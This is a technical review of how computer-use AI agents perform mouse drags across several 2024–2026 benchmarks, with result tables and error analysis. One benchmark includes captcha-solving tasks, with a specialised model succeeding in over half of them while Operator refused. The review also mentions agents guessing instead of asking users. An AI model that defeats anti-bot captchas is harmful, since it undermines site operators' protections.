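A dragged block keeps its position relative to the mouse pointer, so the correct drop point depends on where the agent picked the block up. Suppose the agent has to place a block below a target block that is 40 pixels high and has its top left corner at (310, 120). The dragged block's top left corner then belongs at about (310, 160).

If the agent holds the block at its centre, the pointer is 50 pixels to the right of that corner and 20 below it, so the agent should release the block at (360, 180). If it holds the block 15 pixels from the left edge, it should release it at (325, 180). The correct drop point depends on the state, including where the agent chose to grip the block.

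Zhang and colleagues account for this in their rules, which instruct the model to hold a block 10 to 20 pixels from its left edge. To attach it below another block, the model should release it with the pointer in line with the target's left edge and 15 to 20 pixels below the target's bottom edge. This leaves the block slightly too far left, but close enough to snap into place. If the model held the block from the example at its centre, the same drop point would leave it 50 pixels too far left.

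That may explain why a correct starting point didn't help GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL with stacking. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which valid point they supplied, but their search for valid points usually began at the block's centre. If they supplied the centre, a model that aimed for the target's left edge would have needed to correct for half the block's width. But the drop from 15 successes to 9 is small and could be due to chance.

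To attach a stack above another block, the agent has to release it above the target's top edge by the height of the whole stack, because the pointer holds the stack's top block. A stack 120 pixels high has to be released 120 pixels above that edge. If the agent released it at the edge itself, the stack would overlap the target.

GPT-5's errors were large enough to suggest mistakes of this kind. When it worked without help, the drops that missed landed an average of 36 pixels outside the area of valid drop points, almost the height of a block. With the rules, the average fell to 27 pixels. These distances are approximate because Zhang and colleagues mapped the valid drop points for one grip, and a different grip would shift them.

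GPT-5 also tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly. If its errors had been independent between tries, a 23% success rate would have let it solve about 33 of the 60 tasks at least once in three tries, but it solved only 21. This suggests a consistent misunderstanding or a consistent error in measuring positions, since random slips would have varied more between tries.

### Is the problem planning, perception or knowledge?

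Zhang and colleagues argue that neither planning nor perception is the main limitation. The single-drag test is good evidence that planning isn't, because GPT-5 failed more than three quarters of the time on the first try even though the instruction named the block to move and where to connect it.

The difference between the two modes is weaker evidence, because the command mode replaces the mouse and also gives the agent more information. After every action, the agent gets an exact description of the program, including which blocks are connected. It also gets a list of every available type of block, whereas an agent using the mouse has to find blocks in menus. Zhang and colleagues didn't test commands with screenshots, or mouse actions with the text version of the program, so the effect of the mouse alone is unknown.

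The mouse mode also encouraged a particular error. Its prompt described the numbers in the element list as the "preferred" way to choose a location, but if an agent gives a block's number as the destination of a drag, the software releases the dragged block at the target's centre. In the stacking example, that centre is at (375, 140), so a block gripped at its own centre would land with its corner at (325, 120), about 43 pixels from where it belongs. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often used numbers in this way and missed the area where blocks snap. They decided against correcting the drop point automatically, to keep the mouse mode distinct from the command mode.

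Removing the list didn't solve the problem. On a sample of 24 tasks, GPT-5 completed four with the list and two without it, while Gemini completed two with it and none without it. These are small numbers, but they suggest that the list's help in finding things outweighed the harm from badly placed drops.

A step limit may have added to the failures. The example commands in *ScratchWorld*, the project's code repository, allow 50 steps in both modes. At GPT-5's first-try success rate, a drag would take an average of 4.3 attempts if errors were independent. If every changed block required a drag, an average task would take about 39 drag attempts and a calculation task about 73, not counting the clicks to open menus. Many long tasks would run out of steps even if the agent noticed every failed drag and tried again.

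GPT-5 correctly answered 90.5% of 200 questions testing perception of Scratch screenshots. It read the values in fields almost perfectly (98.4%) and usually recognised whether a partly hidden block was present (93.8%). It was less accurate (78.3%) at judging whether two blocks were connected, a yes-or-no question that guessing would get right about half the time. An agent needs to make this judgement after a drag, because if it mistakes a loose block for a connected one, it will continue building on a broken program.

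None of the questions was about position. A model can read the "10" in a "move 10 steps" block without being able to locate the block's left edge to within 15 pixels. So the test shows that GPT-5 could usually identify what was on the screen, but it doesn't rule out poor perception of distances and edges. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to difficulty turning a correctly perceived screen into precise actions, but an error in measuring the screen would produce the same wrong coordinates.

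The improvement with the rules suggests that the models also fail because they don't know how Scratch behaves. A still screenshot doesn't show how close a block has to be before it snaps, or that holding a stack by its top block keeps the stack together. GPT-5 solved only five more tasks on the first try with the rules, which could be chance, but all three models improved. Counting a task as solved if any of three tries succeeded, the models together solved 45 of 180 cases without help and 73 with the rules.

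Even when given the rules, GPT-5 released the block in the wrong place in 56% of the attempts in which it had picked it up correctly, so not knowing the rules doesn't explain all the errors either. It could have failed to find the relevant edges in the screenshot or to apply the rules to them. Giving the models the exact edge positions along with the rules would help separate these two causes, but the single-drag test didn't include that condition.

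People also have information that the agents lacked. Scratch, like most other block editors, is built with the Blockly library, according to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The new home for Blockly*. Blockly's *Connection previewers* explains that the editor normally shows a marker during a drag to indicate where the block will connect. A person can keep moving the block until the marker appears in the right place, without knowing any rule about pixels.

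ScratchWorld's agents had to choose both ends of the drag in advance and received the next screenshot only after releasing the block. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) notes that most screen agents likewise base each action on earlier observations. The ScratchWorld results therefore measure how well models drag without visual feedback. They don't show how well the stronger models of 2026 would do on these 60 drags, or how much those models would gain from seeing the marker.

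The rules may also need revision. In 2026, Scratch released a new block editor. In the Scratch forum thread *List of bugs with the new block editor update (a.k.a. Spork)*, o97doge called it a rewrite of the blocks interface. If the new editor snaps blocks at different distances, an agent that relies on the old distances could miss.

### Why the agent frameworks didn't solve the problem

Zhang and colleagues tried two existing frameworks that had improved agents on other benchmarks. One was workflow memory, which Wang, Mao and colleagues introduced in *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024). After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, the system extracts a reusable routine from the record, such as "find a place by its name", replaces specific details with placeholders, and gives the routine to the agent in later tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, a GPT-4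 agent with this memory completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written instructions for the sites.

In Scratch, the agents had few successes to extract routines from. Zhang and colleagues argue that this prevented the memory from working and may have added misleading routines. This fits the results for GPT-5, which fell from 11 tasks to 9 with the mouse, and Gemini, which fell from 5 to 4. But Claude rose from 7 to 12, so their statement that the frameworks brought no gains is too broad.

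With commands, the memory reduced Claude's total from 65 completed tasks to 53. Gemini completed five fewer tasks and GPT-5 two more. A lack of successes can't explain these results, since Claude completed most of the tasks. The routines may have distracted the stronger agents from solutions they could work out themselves.

A memory of successful runs is also poorly suited to learning where blocks snap. The coordinates of a successful drag are of little use once the blocks are somewhere else, and a routine such as "attach the new block below the last one" leaves out the offset. Failed drags could be more informative, for instance by showing that releasing a block at the centre of another doesn't connect them, but *Agent Workflow Memory* discards failed runs. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticises it for this and describes later systems,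 such as ReasoningBank, that also learn from failures. ScratchWorld would be a good test of these systems, because the written rules show that a few sentences of the right kind can help.

In the other framework, *Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a general model chooses the action and describes the target in words, and a smaller specialist model finds the coordinates. This division of work did well with older models. On OSWorld tasks with a limit of 15 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 27.0% with Agent S2 and 15.5% with Anthropic's computer-use setup.

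When using the mouse in Scratch, GPT-5 completed 11 tasks without Agent S2 but only 5 with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and Claude had become better than the specialist at locating things, while Gemini benefited because it was weaker at this. GPT-5's result supports that explanation, but Claude lost only one task and Gemini gained only one, too few to show a difference.

The division of labour may also be a problem. A specialist that finds "the 'go to' block" can return a good position for a click. For a drag, the correct drop point may be an empty spot below that block, and it depends on where the dragged block was gripped. Unless the description includes that information, even a specialist with perfect vision couldn't reliably determine the drop point.

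### Commands and keys instead of drags

Agent S2's designers found it hard to locate spreadsheet cells reliably, because users can resize them and move tables around. Instead of using the mouse, the agent supplies a list of cells and values, and a program fills them in. *From Imperative to Declarative* (2025) proposes the same approach for many other controls. With a command such as select_lines, an agent specifies the first and last line, and the software selects the text without a drag.

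Commands can work much better than the mouse when they suit the task. In ScratchWorld's command mode, all three leading models completed more than 60% of the tasks, compared with less than 15% using the mouse. Part of that improvement comes from the text version of the program, but developers who can add commands can often provide one too. An agent that only has to produce a working program then has little reason to drag blocks.

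Someone still has to write the commands. Zhang and colleagues could do this because Scratch, unlike many applications, gives other software access to the program's internal structure. Commands also work only for the actions their designers anticipated, and agents that use a command line have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues want agents to teach children Scratch by demonstrating each step on the screen, but a command that instantly moves a block into place doesn't show a child how to drag it.

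Keyboard controls could avoid the aiming problem while keeping the steps visible. MakeCode, Microsoft's block editor for small classroom computers, added them in 2025 for people who have difficulty using a mouse. The user presses M to start moving a block, then uses the arrow keys to move it between valid positions (Jaqster, 2025, *MakeCode for the micro:bit*). An agent using these controls would choose the drop point from a limited number of connections and would not have to grab the block at a precise spot.

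These controls are becoming more common. Moffatt (2026), in *Blockly v13.0.0 is available now*, announced in June that Blockly would include keyboard navigation by default, and Jaqster (2026), in *MakeCode for the micro:bit 2026*, reported the same change for MakeCode in July. An agent could use the keyboard controls without special access to the program, since it can already press keys. It would still have to choose the right connection and press the arrow keys the right number of times, but it could take a screenshot after each press and check the block's position before putting it down.

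## Dragging to an exact place or along a path

Most drags require more precision than snapping a Scratch block into place. To select a sentence, an agent has to press the mouse button just before the first letter and release it just after the last. To rotate a picture by 45 degrees, it has to work out where the rotation handle should end up. To write a word on a canvas, it has to follow a curve. In each case, it first has to recognise that the task requires a drag.

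*DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) reports how often tasks require dragging in two benchmarks of complete tasks. In OSWorld, 50 of 361 tasks (13.9%) required at least one drag, most often to select spreadsheet cells, highlight text or resize an object. In AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, 96 of 116 tasks (82.8%) did, largely because opening an app usually takes a swipe. A swipe needs only a direction and a rough distance, so the AndroidWorld figure is a poor measure of how often agents need precision.

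### Agents that click when told to drag

*Beyond Clicking* (Liao, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether agents choose to drag at all. Its benchmark has 5,333 text selections in Word, PowerPoint and PDF documents. About three quarters of the instructions mention dragging, as in "Drag to select the last sentence". The others only imply it, as in an instruction to copy a range of text.

The next table gives percentages for agents from 2024 and 2025, and for GUI-Drag-3B, which Liao and colleagues trained. The last two columns cover only cases in which the agent dragged. Dense text means that other selectable text closely surrounds the target.

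| Agent | Chose to drag | Exact selection, isolated text | Exact selection, dense text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 85.7 | 21.4 | 8.1 |
| The same, with a hint to drag | 91.7 | 18.0 | 6.7 |
| Claude's computer-use agent | 47.4 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| The same, with a hint to drag | 96.9 | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 84.6 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| GUI-Drag-3B | 100.0 | 43.6 | 22.9 |

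Agents often clicked even when the instruction explicitly asked for a drag. This is an exception to the usual pattern, because the operation itself was wrong. Liao and colleagues blame training data that consist mostly of clicks. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* reports a result that supports this explanation. After extra training on clicks in common programs, a small model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 26.3% to 41.5%, but its score on a mixture of clicks, drags and drawing fell from 44.4% to 36.5%.

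A hint in the prompt was enough to make Claude drag almost every time, but its aim stayed the same. If Claude dragged equally often in both kinds of text, the hint raised its share of correct selections from about 8% to 15% of all cases. OpenAI's agent gained nothing overall, because it dragged more often but less accurately. (The two companies' published averages seem to be swapped. Claude's, at 18.1%, is higher than both of the scores it should combine.)

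A selection counts as exact only if the drag begins at the first word and ends at the last, with each end within 3 pixels of a reference point halfway up the word's outer edge. Liao and colleagues make an exception at the start or end of a line, where a drag can overshoot and still select the right text. The rule is stricter than a real text editor. The benchmark counts a point 5 pixels too high on a 20-pixel-tall line as a miss, although in an editor it would usually select the same letters.

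Many errors were much larger than that. On average, the ends chosen by OpenAI's agent were about 10 words from the correct ones, and Claude's were similarly far off. A few very large errors may have raised these averages, but an error of 10 words usually means the agent misread the instruction or the page.

To train GUI-Drag-3B, Liao and colleagues had a language model write instructions for screenshots and copy out the text each instruction referred to. Text-recognition software then located that text, and the language model checked the marked result. The researchers added the resulting 161,000 examples to a tenth of the data, mostly clicks, used to train an existing model, Jedi-3B.

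The new model, GUI-Drag-3B, dragged in every test example but selected exactly the right text in only 38.1% of them, an execution gap of 62 percentage points. Every example required a drag, so a model that could only drag would also have chosen the right operation 100% of the time. But GUI-Drag-3B could still click, scoring 88% on ScreenSpot-v2 compared with Jedi-3B's 87%.

Agents can sometimes avoid dragging. Liao and colleagues found three OSWorld tasks for which two people agreed that dragging over text was necessary and more efficient than the alternatives. The agents from OpenAI and Anthropic each completed two of them, frequently by clicking three or four times to select a whole sentence or paragraph. Liao and colleagues call these shortcuts unconventional and less likely to work in other programs. Where they work, the agent can click anywhere in the passage instead of having to hit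 two exact points.

The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have largely overcome the bias towards clicking. In *Learn from Move*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked agents, without mentioning dragging, to place a coloured shape into the matching grey outline. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 succeeded in all 150 cases.

### Reading the right answer from the source file

DragOn, which Bout and colleagues published in June 2026, mostly tests drags without an outline showing exactly where the drag should end. It covers highlighting text, selecting spreadsheet cells, resizing or rotating objects on slides, and moving sliders. The model receives one screenshot and an instruction, and must return the coordinates of the drag's start and end. As in the single-drag test in Scratch, the score depends only on the coordinates.

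To produce millions of training examples, Bout and colleagues took the correct positions from the files behind the screenshots. They describe the method with two formulas:

I = R(S)

B = π(S, Q).

S is the source file, R is the program that draws it, I is the resulting image, and Q is the instruction. The function π calculates the correct region B from S and Q, so no person or model has to find the target in the image.

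How π works depends on the type of file:

- A PDF stores the position of its text, so the software can locate even single letters. One instruction asks for the letters "cem" inside "December".
- A slide file stores the position and size of each shape in units of 1/914,400 of an inch. If a slide 10 inches wide becomes an image 960 pixels wide, an edge at 4,572,000 units is 5 inches from the left, at x = 480.
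- For a spreadsheet, the software fills a cell with a distinctive colour, takes a screenshot, and finds the coloured area. It then restores the cell and takes the final screenshot.
- For a slider, the software calculates the handle's position and the drop point from the track's geometry and the two values.

This avoids text-recognition errors and can mark targets smaller than a word. Bout and colleagues generated 3.5 million training tasks this way, and 1,000 private test tasks, 250 of each of the four types.

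### No leading model above 30%

The table gives success rates in percent. A drag counts only if both ends land in the right regions.

| Model | All | Text | Cells | Sliders | Resizing and rotating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.7 | 7.6 | 37.2 | 57.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.7 | 9.2 | 28.0 | 45.6 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 39.6 | 13.6 |
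| Holo3-35B | 23.2 | 20.8 | 34.4 | 14.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained on DragOn | 35.3 | 33.2 | 13.2 | 62.8 | 32.0 |

Sliders were the easiest type for the two leading models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The older models in FineState-Bench usually found a slider but almost never hit the right point on it, so these results suggest progress, although the two tests differ too much to compare directly. DragOn accepts any drop point in a box of 10 by 10 pixels. On a track where each unit is 4 pixels, an agent asked to set the slider to 40 could leave it anywhere between about 39 and 41.

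Highlighting text was much harder. Some instructions specify a few letters inside a word, and others specify "3 paragraphs starting from paragraph 2". A model can miss the letters by a few pixels or miscount the paragraphs, but DragOn records either error only as a miss.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's zeros on text and cells may be due to image resizing rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic's service may have shrunk these screenshots, and the evaluation may have used Sonnet's coordinates without converting them back. The two task types have the largest screenshots, 1275 by 1650 pixels for text and 1920 by 1080 for cells. Sonnet had some success with the slider and slide tasks, whose images are at most 1280 pixels wide.

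The two Claude models also had to answer without extended thinking, whereas the Qwen models and Holo3 could reason before answering. This probably matters for an instruction such as "make the picture 30% wider", because the model has to estimate the current width, calculate the new one, and convert the difference into a position. The models had only one attempt and could not see the result.

Bout and colleagues work for H Company, which develops Holo3. Both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 beat Holo3 overall, so the ranking doesn't obviously favour the company's product. But the company has an interest in showing that specialised training improves performance.

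Training on DragOn raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 2.3% to 35.3%. Part of this gain may come from learning basic computer use, because Holo3, which has the same architecture, reached 23.2% without that training. More data also didn't help equally on every kind of task. The training set contained almost a million cell-selection tasks, but the trained model got only 13.2% of such tests right, far behind Holo3 and Claude Opus 4.7.

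### Are the resizing errors small?

Bout and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors in resizing are small offsets. They base this on a second scoring with larger target regions:

| Model | Normal region (%) | 10% of the slide (%) | 15% of the slide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained on DragOn | 32.0 | 46.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.8 | 13.6 | 16.0 |

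The explanation fits the paper's own model better than the others, but it accounts for less than half of that model's errors. With the largest region, 37% of them become successes, compared with 8% each for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The larger regions also allow large errors. Normally, the target region is 5% of the object's width and height, or 20 by 10 pixels for a picture of 400 by 200. A region that is 15% of the width and height of a 1280 by 720 slide measures 192 by 108 pixels. A drop point could be 96 pixels too far to the right and still pass, which would make the picture almost a quarter too wide.

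Claude Opus 4.7 must therefore have lost points for other reasons. It may have missed the handle at the start of the drag, since the looser scoring applies only to the drop point. It may also have resized some objects correctly without getting credit. When an agent drags the handle on a picture's right edge, only sideways movement changes the width. Dragging from (700, 300) to (820, 300) therefore has the same effect as dragging to (820, 400), but DragOn accepts only drop points near (820, 300).

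The same applies to rotation. Dropping the handle anywhere in the right direction from the object's centre gives the same angle, but DragOn accepts only points about as far from the centre as the handle was originally. This gave the company's trained model an advantage because its training examples followed the same convention. Bout and colleagues acknowledge that accepting all valid drop points would also be defensible.

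GPT-5.4 scored 25.7% on DragOn but completed 63.6% of 206 hand-made tasks in *Covering Human Action Space*, which has more flexible scoring. To draw a circle from its centre outwards, for example, the model could end the drag anywhere on the circle's edge. The tasks also include single clicks, so scoring explains only part of the difference. GPT-5.4 was weakest at working with text in both tests. *Covering Human Action Space* also analysed failed runs and found that wrong coordinates were far more common in complex operations than in simple clicks.

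### ShowUI-π: moving the pointer step by step

Most agents specify only the start and end points of a drag, and software moves the pointer between them in a straight line. The agent therefore can't produce handwriting or adjust the movement partway through. *ShowUI-π* (Hu, Lin and Shou, 2025) presents a small model that generates the whole movement and checks the screen as it goes.

ShowUI-π represents every mouse action as a series of triplets (x, y, m), where x and y give the pointer's position and m is the state of the button. A click has two triplets in the same place:

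(300, 200, down), (300, 200, up).

A drag has further positions in between, with the button held down until the end:

(300, 200, down), (320, 215, down), …, (500, 260, up).

The same model can thus click, drag in a straight line or follow a curve without a separate tool for each.

It generates the positions by flow matching, a method that some robot-control models also use. The method starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a sensible movement. In its simplest form, it works like this for a single position:

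1. The training software takes a recorded position, say (400, 300), and a random one, say (900, 100).
2. It chooses a point on the straight line between them, such as the halfway point (650, 200).
3. The model receives this point, the screenshot and the instruction. It must predict the full displacement from the random position to the recorded one, which is (−500, 200).
4. The loss is ‖v − u‖², where v is the predicted displacement and u is the correct one.
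5. In use, the model starts from a random position and follows its own predictions in small steps. With ten steps and perfect predictions, each step moves the point by (−50, 20), and the last one reaches (400, 300).

These steps happen inside the model, before the pointer moves. This loss grows with the distance from the correct answer, unlike the loss in ordinary training on written coordinates.

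ShowUI-π plans 20 positions at a time. In the setting that Hu and colleagues prefer, it carries out only the first, then looks at the screen again and makes a new plan. They also changed the loss so that errors at the start and end of a movement count ten times as much as those in the middle, and added a term that penalises movement in the wrong direction. Success in their main test fell from 27.0% to 10.5% without the extra weight at the ends, and to 12.6% without the direction term.

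The model has only 450 million parameters and learned from 20,000 recorded drags. Hu and colleagues trained two other versions on the same recordings, one using a related method called diffusion and one that writes coordinates as text. When each prediction started from the correct earlier position, the flow matching version got 78.6% of end positions right, compared with 47.3% for diffusion and 0.4% for text. The text version's score is so low that it may have trained badly, since larger models that write coordinates do much better on simple drags.

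### A narrow lead

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, also called ScreenDrag but unrelated to the one by Liao and colleagues, has 505 tasks, 101 in each of five areas. It uses recordings instead of live programs. If the agent moves the pointer to within about 20 pixels of a recorded position, it receives the screen image from that point in the recording and continues. The agent succeeds if it reaches the recorded goal.

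The table gives success rates in percent. Captchas are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, and Premiere Pro is a video editor. All the models date from 2025.

| Agent | Files | PowerPoint | Premiere Pro | Captchas | Handwriting | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-π | 13.1 | 22.9 | 8.6 | 55.9 | 34.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 computer use | 86.1 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
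| OpenCUA-7B | 99.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 73.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 53.5 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |

ShowUI-π came first overall, but its lead came from captchas and handwriting. In the other three areas, it averaged 14.9%, compared with 35.6% for Gemini and 22.1% for Operator. It was far worse than the others at dragging a file into a folder, which needs only a straight line between two visible icons. It had also trained on drags from all five areas.

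ShowUI-π's specialised training carried over poorly to the drags that Lin and colleagues had used to test GPT-4o. It got both ends right in 1.7% of cases, compared with GPT-4o's 2.5%. It had to plan those drags from a single screenshot, although it had trained with repeated looks at the screen.

Small errors also seem to add up along the path. In PowerPoint, ShowUI-π got 85.1% of end positions right when each prediction started from the recorded path. When it had to continue from where its own movements had left it, it completed only 22.9% of tasks. For handwriting, the figures were 93.1% and 34.3%. The two tests measure success differently, but training only on correct paths, as in PAGER's first stage, could explain the drop.

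### Failures of the model and failures of the tool

Many of the other agents' zeros are weak evidence about their aim. Operator refused to solve captchas because of its safety rules. Gemini also refused some of them, and in the handwriting tasks it always called a tool for opening a browser, which is a wrong choice of operation. To limit costs, the agents other than ShowUI-π also had only three actions per task, and three straight drags aren't enough to write "Starlit grin".

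Rotation in PowerPoint is a less clear case. Hu and colleagues observed that OpenCUA-7B and Operator often found the rotation handle and planned the right movement, but their tools only allowed drags in a straight line. They conclude that the agents had the right plan but no means of carrying it out.

But a straight drag should be enough. Bout and colleagues explain that the angle depends only on the direction from the object's centre to the drop point. Suppose the handle is 150 pixels above the centre and the agent has to rotate the object 45 degrees clockwise. It can drag the handle 106 pixels right and 44 pixels down. This line is never more than about 11 pixels from the circular path, so it would probably also stay within the benchmark's tolerance. An agent that found the handle but failed to rotate the object correctly therefore probably chose the wrong drop point, which is an error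 in the parameters.

Other failures clearly came from the models. Seed-1.6-Vision and Qwen3-VL-32B sometimes picked up a file correctly but released it well short of the folder, while OpenCUA-32B sometimes dragged too far. The smaller Qwen3-VL models clicked repeatedly instead of dragging, the same bias that Liao and colleagues had found. When asked to write "Alice Brown" on a canvas, Seed-1.6-Vision moved the pointer towards a button in the corner of the window. Hu and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't count them. Some must be rare, since OpenCUA-32B completed 97% of the file drags.

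Newer tools no longer limit agents to straight lines. In Lu and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra controlled the mouse by writing Python code, so it could move the pointer along any path and take screenshots as it moved.

### When the agent has to learn how the screen responds

Seeing the screen during a drag matters most when the agent can't predict how far an object will move. Lu and colleagues created this situation by changing the task with the shape and the outline. In the changed version, the pointer stays in the centre of the screen and the view moves instead, as in many 3D games. A held object moves by

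distance moved = g × distance commanded,

where the factor g is between 0.5 and 0.8 or between 1.2 and 1.5. It changes from one task to the next, and the agent isn't told its value.

Suppose the outline is 200 pixels to the right and g is 0.5. If the agent moves the mouse 200 pixels, the object travels only 100. If the agent looks at the result before releasing the button, it can work out g and move the mouse another 200 pixels. Otherwise, it leaves the object halfway to the outline.

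Lu and colleagues also tested two controls that rotate part of a picture until it matches its surroundings. One responds to sideways movement and the other to movement around an outer ring. The agent doesn't know in advance how far a given movement will turn the picture, or in which direction, and only the first release of the button counts. The table gives success rates in percent for 150 tasks of each type. Lu and colleagues trained the last model, LatentLearner-9B, for these tasks.

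| Agent | Ordinary drag | Drag with moving view | Rotation, sideways movement | Rotation, outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 2.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 16.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 100.0 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 5.3 |
| LatentLearner-9B | 96.0 | 41.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

The general models could look at the picture before releasing the button. Some runs went wrong because the agent released the button before seeing any effect, or pressed it without checking how the view had shifted. In other runs, the agents held the button, watched the picture turn and corrected their movement, but not reliably. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reached the right angle and then kept moving.

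Models scored near zero with the moving view partly because it was unfamiliar. Lu and colleagues added two sentences to GPT-6 Astra's instructions, telling it to explore first and describing the environment as "egocentric", meaning that the view moves with the mouse. Its successes rose from 1 to 11 out of 50. In most office programs, a dragged object follows the pointer, so these scores don't measure how often ordinary drags succeed. They show that a model that can drag perfectly under normal conditions may still fail when the same movement has a different effect.

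Lu and colleagues trained three versions of a 9-billion-parameter model. The first had to specify each drag in a single command. It completed every ordinary drag but none of the drags with the moving view. The second could press, move and release separately and saw a new screenshot after each action, but its training examples contained only one movement before each press or release. It completed 12.0% of the drags with the moving view. The third, LatentLearner-9B, learned from examples with several movements and corrections, and completed 41.3% of them. Further training by trial and error raised this to 92.0%.

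This training used the same range of values for g as the test, so the model may not work as well with programs that respond differently. But it learned to adjust its movements to g. The ideal command is proportional to 1/g, and the correlation between 1/g and the size of the model's movements, relative to the remaining distance, rose from 0.61 to 0.80 after the further training.

For ordinary clicks, looking again after each movement helped much less. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to move the pointer, check its position and correct it before clicking. It averaged 67.4% on five click benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a version that clicked immediately.

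## How much of the failure on ordinary software tasks is imprecise execution

Tests that have models operate canvases, sliders and drags focus on actions that need precision. Ordinary office work mixes a few such actions with typing, clicking large buttons and deciding what to do next. A model can therefore be poor at exact drags and still finish most office tasks.

OSWorld, which appeared in April 2024, is the best-known test of such mixed work. It has 369 tasks on a real desktop, most of them in one or two programs, and a typical task takes a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presents a revised version. After each run, a program checks only the machine's final state, so researchers have to examine the runs to find out why an agent failed.

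### Which actions make progress

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 longer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent must complete in order. The tasks involve three or four programs on average. Annotators marked whether each step in recorded runs made progress towards a subgoal or completed it. The researchers used these labels to select an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then assessed runs by 14 models.

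The table shows seven of them. A task counts as completed if the agent achieved every feasible subgoal. The last three columns give the percentage of actions of each type that made progress.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Steps per task | Clicks | Drags and pointer movements | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7 | 67 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 99 | 86.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 |
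| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4 | 109 | 88.0 | 44.9 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 76 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 53 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0 | 72 | 83.1 | 76.8 | 73.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9 | 201 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare Opus 5's 75.7% with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld, although elsewhere they attribute the 83.4% only to "the top Opus model". The tasks behind the lower score are also longer, involve more programs and sometimes use unfamiliar versions of Linux, so the drop needn't come from poor clicking.

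All seven models made less progress with drags than with clicks. Poor aim is one possible reason, but an action can also make no progress because the agent accurately clicked the wrong menu. Keyboard actions need no coordinates, and 7% of Opus 5's made no progress. If Opus 5 makes mistakes unrelated to aim at the same rate when using the mouse, poor aim explains about 4 percentage points of the 11% of its clicks that made no progress, and about 19 points of the 26% of its drags. This estimate is crude because agents use the keyboard and the mouse for different things. The method doesn't work for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose keyboard actions made less progress than its clicks.

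Wang, Zhang and colleagues found clear misses frequently in MiniMax M3's runs but rarely in those of Claude and GPT-5.6. In one run, MiniMax M3 tried to close a window but clicked beside the "x".

From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the two older Opus models, the share of drags that made progress rose from 41% to 74%, and the share of clicks that did so rose from 86% to 92.5%. The share of tasks completed rose by only one percentage point, or about three tasks, but the number of steps per task fell by a third. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that better pointer control mainly saved time, since an agent with enough steps can repeat a failed drag or find another way.

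Repeated attempts may be enough for a short task but not for a chain of nine subgoals. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld's short tasks but only 28.9% here, and it needed 21 steps for each subgoal it completed, compared with 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figures for single actions are less reliable than those for tasks. The judge agreed with people in 94.1% of cases on whether an agent had completed a subgoal. On whether a step had made progress, it scored 74.7 out of 100 on a measure of agreement, while a second human annotator scored 94.1.

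### Long workflows

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), published in June, is a much harder test. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file a travel expense claim in one task, the agent must read the policy, find receipts in an email inbox, check them against bank records, look up an employee number in an earlier claim and respond to messages that arrive while it works. One agent took 493 steps and earned 76% of the credit, losing the rest because of a wrong location for the daily allowance and some missing images.

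Each task in the benchmark has about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the weighted share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passes, and the strict score is the share of tasks in which it passes all of them. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%.

XLANG Lab concludes that these failures "are not about basic GUI control or coding". It says agents forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed instead of asking the user and didn't check their work.

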